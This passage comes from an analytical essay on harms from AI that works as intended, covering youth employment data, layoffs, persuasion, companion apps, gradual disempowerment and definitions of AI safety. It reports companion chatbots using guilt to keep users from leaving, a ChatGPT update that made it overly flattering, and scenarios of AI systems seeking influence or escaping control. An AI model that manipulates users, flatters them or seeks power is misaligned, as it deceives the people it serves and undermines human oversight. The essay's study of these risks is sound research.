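Work on AI safety has since incorporated part of this criticism. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced a taxonomy of functionality failures in its chapter on malfunctions.

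### How much of the argument holds in 2026

In 2022, Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of a highly intelligent AI "extremely premature". The best models of 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so it is no longer reasonable to assume in general that AI does not work. But better models do not solve every problem on the list. No model can read criminality from a face, and a firm can still buy a poor product or use a good one for the wrong task.

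AI still fails at work often enough for researchers to study. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) started with 1,256 incidents recorded up to November 2025 and found 214 in which AI was doing a recognisable work task. They asked workers who knew those tasks which traits they would want in an AI system, using 12 pairs of opposites such as "practical" and "imaginative". A language model then read the news reports and judged whether the AI had shown a trait the workers didn't want, and whether the incident would have happened without it. By this method, an unwanted trait had caused 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84%.

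That figure is less striking than it sounds. The most common mismatch was an AI that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise", which often means that it made mistakes. The study also included only cases in which something had already gone wrong, so it cannot show how often AI at work goes well.

Workers may also hide failures by making up for them. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues cite several earlier studies of this extra labour, and *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) describes one of them, a study by Fox and colleagues of two waste-handling sites. Staff there kept adjusting, troubleshooting and repairing AI systems that fell short of what they were supposed to do. Fox and colleagues called this "patchwork" and noted that it conceals both the system's faults and the person correcting them. The repair test counts the extra work as harm from malfunction, because a better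 system would make it unnecessary.

The benefits also seem to have been uneven across firms. The Banque de France, the French central bank, surveyed firms with 20 or more employees in early 2026, and 31% of those using generative AI said they had already seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The other 69% may have used it too little or too recently to notice any, so AI had not necessarily failed at those firms.

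Some apparent malfunctions look more like AI working as intended. Amazon managed its Flex delivery drivers with an algorithm that dismissed people largely for lateness, even when traffic or weather had delayed them. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues treat this as a design error, but they also quote an engineer who said that Amazon considered the programme a great success whose benefits far outweighed the "collateral damage". If managers knew about the unfair dismissals and left the system alone, it was doing what Amazon wanted when it caused the harm.

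An employer may also replace people with AI that does the job less well, if it is cheap enough. Some firms change their plans before they know how well the AI will work. According to Gizmodo, the global chairman of the accounting firm PwC said that the firm had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026 because it now had AI. Raji and colleagues are right that buyers and critics should check whether a system works, but a system that works badly can still displace workers.

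### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed group of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

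They found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 1,000 young workers in the most exposed jobs in November 2022, there were about 890 in June 2026. There would have been 1,100 if those jobs had grown like the others. The difference between 890 and 1,100 is the 19% gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. Only about half of it is an actual fall in employment, and the rest is growth that did not happen.

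The gap could also overstate the loss. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and becomes a care worker lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group, so the same person widens the gap twice.

The decline came from reduced hiring, not from dismissals. Young people became less likely to leave their jobs, whether by choice or not, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. The number of British dockers fell in much the same way in the 1970s. Base pay in exposed jobs has not changed much.

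If AI is the cause, this harm comes from AI working as intended. A more accurate model would not lead firms to hire more juniors, and there is no bad actor to remove. Employers save money because they no longer have to pay those salaries, so the harm is the means to the saving, even though nobody is dismissed.

### France, Ireland and Canada

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found that since the end of 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring in office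 jobs fell by 28% and that the study covered more than 1,500 occupations.

Those numbers do not translate directly into lost jobs. Bergeaud and colleagues found that fewer contracts were ending as well, and when fewer people leave, firms have fewer places to fill. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

An Irish government report, which Gizmodo describes, also concluded that AI had affected hiring much more than it had displaced existing workers.

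The evidence from Canada is less clear. Between November 2022 and December 2025, total employment grew both in occupations more exposed to AI and in less exposed ones. It grew more slowly for younger workers, but also for people with less education, who are less likely to work in the most exposed occupations, so AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Banque du Canada's *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* reports little sign of a large effect, but some indications that certain people are finding it harder to get work in the most exposed occupations.

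### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Some companies dismiss people and give AI as the reason. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), reports that the first such redundancies have been mainly in finance and information technology, the industries most exposed to AI.

Any count of these layoffs depends on what companies choose to say, and could be too high or too low. DG Trésor warns that some firms blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. An executive who hired too many people in 2021, for example, may prefer to blame AI. But a company that fears bad publicity may not mention AI at all, and no count of layoffs includes people whom firms never hired.

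Layoffs may still play some part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California that layoffs have been more common among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI, although reduced hiring explains the gap in their own data.

### AI or a weak hiring market?

These studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they measure different things. Total employment can grow while hiring of young people falls, since workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. If employers adjust by not hiring, layoffs can stay low while the gap among young workers grows. The studies differ mainly on what is causing the decline among young workers.

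A general slowdown in hiring could produce much of this pattern even if AI had no effect, because it hurts 22-year-olds looking for a first job more than 45-year-old accountants who already have one. Occupations exposed to AI also require degrees more often, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, the age group in which the gap appears.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing employment growth in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth, while allowing for other differences between them. The table gives the gap for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

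| What the comparison allows for | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1* | −5.9* |
| All three | −8.0* | −5.1* |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, but education explains a good deal of it. Something other than AI may have gone wrong for graduates. Or AI may be best at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which is hard to explain if the problem affects only graduates.

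Two other findings are reasons for caution. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, although they had roughly returned to their earlier relative positions by November 2022. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

Data on how people use AI provides better evidence. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its Claude models hand over whole tasks or work through them with the model's help. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing over tasks was common, but showed no such pattern in those where working with the model was common. The link between handing over tasks and falling employment was strongest for the youngest workers and weakened with age. A general hiring slump would not obviously produce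 these differences between occupations.

Output can also help distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by weak demand. When demand is weak, a firm usually sells less and employs fewer people, but when a machine takes over work, output can rise as employment falls. Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), of the French statistics office, report that employment in computer programming has turned down over two years in both France and the United States while value added has been rising. The decline has mostly affected new entrants. This is strong evidence against weak demand as the cause but weaker evidence for AI, because sending work abroad or correcting for too much hiring in the pandemic could have a similar effect.

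Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can mislead us about AI's effect on jobs. A Banque de France (2026) analysis found that in manufacturing and services, euro-area firms that use AI more also expect faster employment growth, but this may be because growing firms have more money to spend on AI. Firms that adopt AI may also take customers from rivals that don't, so the job losses appear at the firms without AI.

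The best evidence would come from similar firms that got the same AI system at different times, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. The next best would come from a recovery in hiring. If young people in exposed jobs then catch up, the slump was probably the main cause, but if they stay behind, AI becomes the more likely explanation. AI probably accounts for part of the gap among young workers, but current data don't show whether that part is small or most of the gap.

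### Persuasion

AI can also do harm by changing people's minds. Li and colleagues found 95 incidents of political manipulation or interference. Many involved deepfakes that spread false stories about politicians, groups of voters or current events. This harm counts as misuse because removing the person responsible would have prevented it.

Persuasion is harder to judge when nobody is obviously to blame. If a chatbot persuades someone to give to a good charity and they never regret it, they are no worse off. Persuasion does leave people worse off if the message is false, or if it works only because nobody knows who is behind it.

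For persuasion, the result of the repair test depends on what the persuader wants. A fraudster who uses AI to steal people's savings is misusing it. A political party that uses AI to win votes usually believes it is doing good, and a better model would only make the party more persuasive. Any harm to the voters then comes from intended operation, and it is harm as means, because the party is paying to change their minds. A developer might have trouble telling the fraudster's conversations from the party's.

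The harm also depends on whether the persuasion succeeds. Raji and colleagues thought critics had taken the industry's boasts about its influence too seriously. One of their examples is the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, whose product was "barely better than chance" at giving people the right personality scores. But software that sorts people by personality is very different from a chatbot that can answer each person's objections, so the failure of that product is weak evidence of how persuasive current models are.

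Even a weak effect could matter if the owner of a popular chatbot had it quietly favour one side in millions of conversations. No single user would notice, so any damage would be a clear example of harm in aggregate.

### Products that hold people's attention

Some companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, make it harder for users to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of six popular apps. In roughly two out of five, the chatbot replied with an appeal to guilt, a hint that the user was about to miss something, or a similar tactic. In experiments with American adults, such replies kept people in the conversation longer, mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

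Staying online for a few extra minutes is a small harm, and companion apps can also help people. In earlier research, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Evidence of lasting damage is harder to get, partly because the damage builds up slowly. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues found almost no cases of excessively agreeable AI at work among the incidents they studied, and they suggest that such cases may take time to surface or may not be newsworthy.

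A company may have designed its chatbot to cling when users say goodbye, or the chatbot may have picked up the behavior in training. Whether the behavior counts as a malfunction depends on what the company does when it finds out, as with the insurer's agent that hurried confused customers away. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the update had made the chatbot far too flattering. OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. By the repair test, the flattery was a malfunction because OpenAI repaired it by withdrawing the update.

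Courts may not need to decide whether an AI system malfunctioned to hold its maker liable. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself to proceed with most of her lawsuit against the companion-app company Character.AI. The judge accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the app had caused the death. But under American product law, a design can be defective even if the product works exactly as the manufacturer intended, provided that a reasonable and safer alternative was available.

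## Could AI that works as intended cause a catastrophe?

The harm that AI working as intended has done so far is nowhere near catastrophic. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) defines "civilizational devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. An existential catastrophe, which would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, would be worse still. Some researchers argue that AI could cause disasters on this scale even if every system did what its developer and deployer wanted.

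### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that governments and firms serve people partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, while firms need staff and customers. Most customers have money to spend because they work. In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to labour for over a century. People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

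Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. Large institutions mostly serve people, because people can steer them and because they depend on people's work.
2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly all of that work.
3. Competition pushes firms and states to make the substitution, and those that refuse fall behind.
4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, who have less power to insist.
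5. The economy, the state and culture influence one another, so when one stops serving people the others become more likely to follow.
6. People eventually lose the ability to command resources or affect decisions, and cannot get it back.

Oil states are the nearest existing example of the fourth step. A government funded by oil can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax have less influence over it. Political scientists call such countries rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by taxes on AI companies to behave in much the same way.

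The fifth step explains why redistributing the money from AI might not be enough. Suppose a country taxes its AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. Nobody is poor, but people now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If it later cuts the payments, they cannot threaten to stop working. The payments therefore make people rely more on the state staying responsive to them.

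In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable while AI systems make most decisions and use most resources. World output would be growing, so this would not meet Bostrom's bar for devastation, but it could still be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent. In the more extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities.

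This would be harm from AI that works as intended. Kulveit and colleagues say the drift could happen while each AI system successfully pursued the goals it was given, and that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop it.

### The premises that matter most

The first step is plausible, but governments don't look after people only because they need them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Neither example is conclusive, since pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

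The argument succeeds only if its second step is almost completely true. Containers had replaced much of the West Coast dockers' work by 1971, but employers still needed some of them, so their strike that year had force. Workers who do the last tenth of a job can have a lot of bargaining power. People might therefore have much more influence in an economy where AI did 90% of the work than in one where it did everything.

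The argument depends most on its last step, which has the least evidence behind it. People would begin the transition with votes, property, courts and armies, and the loss would become permanent only if they failed to use these while they still worked. Kulveit and colleagues argue that no one has a plausible plan for preventing this, but they think people can still intervene.

### Earlier versions of the argument

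Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, and much less useful for goals they can't. For example, a system might lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from coming forward. In his scenario, people at first notice such problems and choose better measures. Over time the systems become too complicated for anyone to correct, and society pursues targets that no longer match what people want.

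Christiano attributes this to a failure to align AI with people's intentions, so it is not a clear case of AI working as intended. It resembles the insurer's agent that hurried customers away, except that showing managers what the system was doing would eventually not settle the question, because nobody would understand its behavior well enough. The second half of *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which is clearly misalignment.

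In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) puts more of the blame on competition. In one story, companies buy software that manages staff and negotiates deals, and any company that refuses it falls behind. Highly automated firms in mining, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another because they can close deals faster. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. Eventually this "production web" uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

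Critch tells several versions of the story, varying whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether the banks keep up, but they all end the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. The group still gets there if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI would therefore not be enough to change the outcome.

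One objection is that the companies' owners die too. An AI system that really served a board of directors would presumably warn them that the business was destroying the air they breathe. Critch partly concedes this, since the companies' true objectives in the story are opaque and turn out to conflict with human survival. The story therefore mixes competitive pressure with misalignment, which makes it a weaker example of harm from AI that works as intended.

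Critch and Russell (2023) later placed the production web under "diffusion of responsibility" in *TASRA*, their classification of large-scale AI risks. This type covers harm from automated processes for which no single institution is mainly responsible. The other five types depend on what a system's creators intended. A real example of diffusion of responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of American shares by more than $1 trillion within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage.

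Another of their stories is a better example of AI working as intended. Employers use an algorithm to reject job applicants who it predicts are likely to be arrested. The rejected applicants struggle to find work, and some steal to get by. Police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so more of the rejected applicants are arrested and the predictions come true. More accurate predictions would not help the innocent people caught in this cycle, because the prediction itself makes their arrest more likely. This would be a serious injustice, but much less severe than a catastrophe.

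### Small harms that add up

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals or coordinating governments. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the urn contains no black ball, though he does not claim that it contains one.

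One kind of black ball gives many people a reason to do something slightly damaging. Bostrom's example is a worse version of global warming. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, ordinary driving, heating and farming might have led to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. This could have happened without anyone wanting the damage, and no single driver could have prevented it.

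This could happen with AI. The invented insurer saves £7 million a year by replacing its call centre. Suppose a thousand firms face the same choice, and each closure also does £10 million of damage through lost spending and tax revenue, spread evenly across all the firms. A firm that closes its centre gains £7 million and bears only £10,000 of the damage it causes, so it is better off closing whatever the others do. But if all thousand close their centres, each bears £10 million of damage and ends up £3 million worse off. A firm that kept its centre open would lose even more, nearly £10 million, because it would bear the damage from the other closures without the saving.

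This result holds only if the damage exceeds the saving. Shipping containers probably brought much more gain than loss overall, even though particular port districts suffered for decades. Nobody has shown that replacing office workers would do more harm than good overall, let alone enough harm to devastate a civilisation. Bostrom's reasoning shows that ordinary incentives would not stop such a process if it began.

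### Finding hidden missiles

Another kind of black ball gives a few powerful actors a reason to cause enormous destruction. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could do so fairly reliably, in large part because strategists thought it practically impossible to destroy all of an enemy's missile submarines at once. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes those submarines easy to track. The side that struck first might then escape largely unharmed, so in a crisis each government would have reason to attack before the other did.

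Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested that AI could be part of such a technology if it could pick out submarines and mobile launchers from huge amounts of sensor data. This is the clearest example of how AI that works as intended could cause a sudden catastrophe. A more accurate system would increase the danger, and the governments using it might want only to protect themselves.

The tracking would have to be extremely good, however. Suppose a country keeps ten submarines at sea and its rival has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the rival destroys all ten only about 60% of the time, which leaves a 40% risk of nuclear retaliation. Even at 99% per submarine, the risk is nearly 10%. Few governments would accept those odds in peacetime, but one that expected to be attacked within hours might. The country with the submarines might also keep its nuclear forces ready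 to launch at short notice as soon as it suspected its submarines could be found.

Countries can respond to better tracking with quieter submarines, decoys or more launchers on land. The Soviet Union deployed road-mobile missiles in 1985, which partly restored stability. AI may help countries hide weapons as well as find them. No software can recover a signal that the sensors never picked up.

Critch describes a related danger, a "flash war" between two countries whose automated systems are set to retaliate immediately. In that story the war starts because one system malfunctions, so a repair would have prevented it, whereas the danger from submarine tracking comes from the system's accuracy.

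### AI that obeys whoever runs it

Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay orders or leak them. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as one of the main limits on what governments can do to their citizens. The threat of mass protest is another. AI could weaken both by doing the work of police, intelligence officers and soldiers, and by predicting unrest early enough to stop it.

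AI that works as intended could help a ruler suppress protests by reducing the number of people whose cooperation the ruler needs. Suppose breaking up a protest takes 10,000 police officers. The ruler has to worry about how many will refuse and whether some will join the protesters. If 50 people operating drones and surveillance systems can do the same job, the ruler can choose them for their loyalty. Making these systems better at following their operators' instructions would increase the risk.

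If a general uses such a system to seize power, the harm comes from misuse, and removing the general would prevent it. But elected governments might automate their police and armies years earlier for ordinary reasons, such as cost, safety or keeping up with a rival. Each purchase could work as planned and still make a later coup easier. Systems working as intended would have removed the safeguard of relying on human police and soldiers, even though someone would still have to misuse those systems to cause the harm.

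This argument needs fewer assumptions than gradual disempowerment. It does not require AI to take over the whole economy, or people to lose control to machines, since some people would gain control over the rest. A commenter on the forum version of *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argued that the trends it describes are more likely to concentrate power in some humans, or in plainly misaligned AI, than to disempower everyone. One partial defence is to build systems that refuse unlawful orders, but somebody would have to decide what counts as unlawful, and governments might not buy the systems.

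### Is displacement different this time?

Containers and harvesting machines did not leave whole countries without work, because each replaced one kind of work and many displaced workers could move to jobs that the machines could not do.

AI can do far more kinds of work than earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues contrast it with the calculator, which did arithmetic while people still decided what to calculate and why. AI increasingly makes those decisions too. A call-centre worker who retrains as a bookkeeper, a translator or a programmer is moving to another job that AI can partly do. Physical work is a more promising option for now, but it would have to absorb a very large number of people, and robots may later do that work too.

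The cotton pickers and dockworkers also had more time. Machines took about sixteen years to go from 10% to 90% of the American cotton harvest, and West Coast dock hours took about ten years after 1966 to fall by half. The tomato harvester spread faster, taking over almost all of California's canning crop in eight years.

AI's abilities are changing much more quickly than that. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*. This is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put it at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours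 on newer, harder tasks. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year retraining course.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also from November 2026, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens, many displaced workers would have no other office job to retrain for.

But being able to do a task is different from doing it throughout the economy. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and an AI meets the standard if it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Similarly, the mechanical cotton picker impressed people in demonstrations about two decades before machines picked even a tenth of the cotton in any region.

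### Slow adoption and new work

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades because of this gap between ability and use. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI products may have to learn separately in each industry. Adoption is even slower where errors are dangerous. For example, one tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

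They also cite an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The survey predates models that could do an hour of skilled software work. Firms also don't have to rebuild their offices to use AI agents, whereas they had to rebuild factories to use electric motors. The point about habits and organisations still holds, but decades looks like a long estimate for office work.

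Slow adoption would make job displacement much easier to bear, because more of the adjustment could happen as people retired. It would help less with gradual disempowerment, which does not depend on speed. A loss of influence that took forty years could be as permanent as one that took four, although people would have more chances to stop it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control, and think controlling AI will make up more and more of people's work. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would last, because a company that waits for human approval would lose to one that doesn't. Who is right probably depends on the industry. A share-trading firm loses money if it waits a second, while a hospital or an insurer can usually wait for a person to check an important decision.

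Many economists also expect new work to replace the old, as mostly happened in earlier waves of automation. When machines make something cheap, people spend the money they save on other things, which creates work for those who provide them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that automated work loses value, so people move to tasks AI can't yet do, including some that don't exist today.

The new work might pay very little. If AI could do an hour's bookkeeping for £1, a person could still find work as a bookkeeper, but only for about £1 an hour unless customers were willing to pay more for a human. Wages would fall less if computing power stayed scarce and expensive, or if people kept wanting human carers, teachers and performers. New jobs would therefore prevent mass poverty only if they paid enough to live on, and even then they would not prevent disempowerment if both employers and governments could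 easily do without the workers.

### Would people notice in time?

Some critics of the idea of gradual disempowerment think well-aligned AI would largely prevent it. Shareholders, voters and ministers could ask their AI advisers whether a decision would cause them to lose control, and would get honest answers. Since powerful people rarely want to lose power, they would act on any warnings. On this view, people would have to ignore good advice for a long time before they lost control permanently.

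Kulveit and colleagues replied in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that even perfectly aligned personal AI representatives would not necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favour. Even if all thousand firms in the earlier example received accurate warnings, each would still gain by closing its call centre. Advice helps most when the recipient can fix the problem alone. When nobody can, the advice has to lead to an enforced agreement. AI might help with that too, by drafting terms or checking compliance.

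Much also depends on how large an advantage firms and countries gain by ignoring human needs. For example, some owners might care only about growth and reinvest 99% of their income, while others spend more on themselves and reinvest 95%. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, then by the time the first group is 10,000 times richer, the second is about 6,900 times richer. Looking after people would cost them surprisingly little. But this is reassuring only for people who own something to reinvest and whose property rights hold, not for people who live on wages.

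Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out resistance. The scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse, but little that would slow it down, such as protest, new political movements or a change in how people see AI. Societies seldom move towards disaster without resisting. The dockers' strikes and the farm workers' lawsuit are small examples of resistance, though only the dockers won much.

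Jedlička is not entirely reassured by this, arguing that expecting very powerful AI could itself cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. Resistance may also depend on timing. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so people would have the most leverage before AI could replace them, when the danger would still look speculative.

### Evidence that would favour each side

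Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking labour's share of national income, the share of major company decisions made by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. The table lists other observations that would help decide between their view and the replies.

| What to watch | Would support the fear of disempowerment | Would support the replies |
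|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | A long fall as AI spreads | Little change as AI spreads |
| Displaced workers | AI soon takes over their new jobs as well | They find lasting work at similar pay |
| Human control in firms | Firms that keep it lose business to those that don't | Firms that keep it compete well |
| Warnings of lost control | Leaders believe them but carry on | Leaders change course or reach agreements |
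| Governments funded by AI profits | They become less responsive to voters | Voters keep winning costly concessions |

Wages could be a misleading guide. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, AI takes over all tasks within a fixed time, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. Several years of rising pay would therefore fit both views, as does the continued growth in total employment in payroll data. It would be more useful to learn whether people who leave the first occupations in which AI can do nearly everything find work that AI does not take over next.

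## Should harms from intended operation count as AI safety?

Researchers disagree about whether "AI safety" should cover job losses and other harms from AI that works as intended. The definition influences which research gets funded and which experts governments consult.

### Any harm from AI

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a very broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception. On this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems, whatever the cause of the harm. They count economic harm, so research on sparing the invented insurer's 300 call-centre staff from hardship would qualify, as would research on stopping a superhuman system from seizing power.

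They compare this definition with two narrower ones. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophes from future systems. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, so research counts only if it uses that discipline's methods. They argue that a good definition should explain why the field's central projects belong together and should help reduce harm.

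The narrower definitions poorly explain what the field has in common. Much standard safety research, such as making models harder to trick, uses today's models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. The engineering definition would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would have reason to seek power, which has been central to the field.

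To test which definition would reduce harm most, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first funds whatever it expects to prevent the most harm. The second and third do the same, but the second considers only catastrophes and the third considers only engineering. Since these two rule out some useful projects and experts, they should prevent less harm than the first.

This second argument is nearly true by definition, because a community that always picks the best project will beat one with fewer choices. But real funders can't compare every project with every other, and specialists may be better judges of the projects they know. The argument from common causes is more convincing, but it applies better to hate speech than to displacement, because the insurer's agent has no bad training data to remove.

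Even the broad definition leaves some questions out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place debates about legitimate power, and about justice for people AI has already harmed, mostly outside AI safety. By that reasoning, studying whether severance pay reduces hardship would count as safety research, but asking what the insurer owes its staff would not.

They also omit a third way to narrow the field, which is to count only unintended harms. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example of something like their own view, but the passage they quote concerns "unintended and harmful behavior", which would exclude the call centre. Someone can therefore say that AI safety is about preventing harm and still leave out harm from intended operation.

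### Physical and psychological harm

*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the University of York, starts from system safety, which engineers developed for industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In that discipline, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm, and harm has traditionally meant physical damage to people, property or the environment. The draft would add psychological harm, defined broadly as emotional or mental suffering or distress, but not systemic harm, meaning damage to whole communities or institutions, such as entrenched discrimination or the erosion of democracy.

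Their main reason is practical. Safety engineers have to identify a risk, analyse how likely and severe it is, and evaluate whether it is acceptable. One of their tools is the bow-tie diagram, which has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls that could prevent the event go between the causes and the event, and controls that could limit the damage go between the event and the consequences. For a chatbot that produces abusive messages, a cause might be poor monitoring, and a preventive control might be more testing with hostile prompts. A consequence might be a user's distress, and limits on use could reduce it.

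An engineer could draw a similar diagram for the call centre's closure. The causes would include a cheap agent and competition from other insurers, and the controls after the event would include severance pay and retraining. But, as with OpenAI's capability tests, the agent's answers could not show how likely the job losses were. The agent's developer also controls few of the measures that would help.

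Fearnley and colleagues are therefore right that displacement fits badly into existing safety assessments, but it can still be studied. Economists followed British dockers for forty years using census records, which is a workable method, though not an engineering one. The York proposal leaves such work to "ethical AI", a larger category that covers economic, social and political harms as well as safety harms.

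The York boundary depends on the kind of harm, not on whether anything malfunctioned, so it includes some harm from intended operation. One of the examples is Dora, an automated assistant that holds clinical conversations by telephone with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If Dora handles all the easy cases, clinicians may see only the difficult ones and burn out sooner, and a more capable Dora could make this worse.

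By the same reasoning, part of the harm from displacement could count as an AI safety issue, since losing a job can cause severe distress. Fearnley and colleagues might answer that they mainly want to protect users, but the people at risk in the Dora example are the clinicians who work alongside Dora, not the patients who talk to it.

The table applies four definitions to the same harms. In the York column, "yes" means the harm is of a relevant kind, but the system would be unsafe only if the risk were also unacceptable.

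| Harm | Any harm from AI | Catastrophes only | Unintended behaviour only | York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes control and kills millions of people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A faulty chatbot abuses a user, who becomes depressed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dora leaves clinicians with only hard cases, and they burn out | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| An AI agent replaces 300 call-centre staff | Yes | No | No | Only the psychological harm |

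The history of the term "safety" does not settle whether it should cover harms from intended operation. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how the term has spread to new kinds of harm and to milder ones. Systemic injustice and existential risk are both additions to the engineering definition. Concern about jobs dates back to at least 2015, when *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* put AI's economic impact first among its short-term priorities, beginning with forecasts of which jobs machines would take over and when.

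### Krueger's case against "accident" and "misuse"

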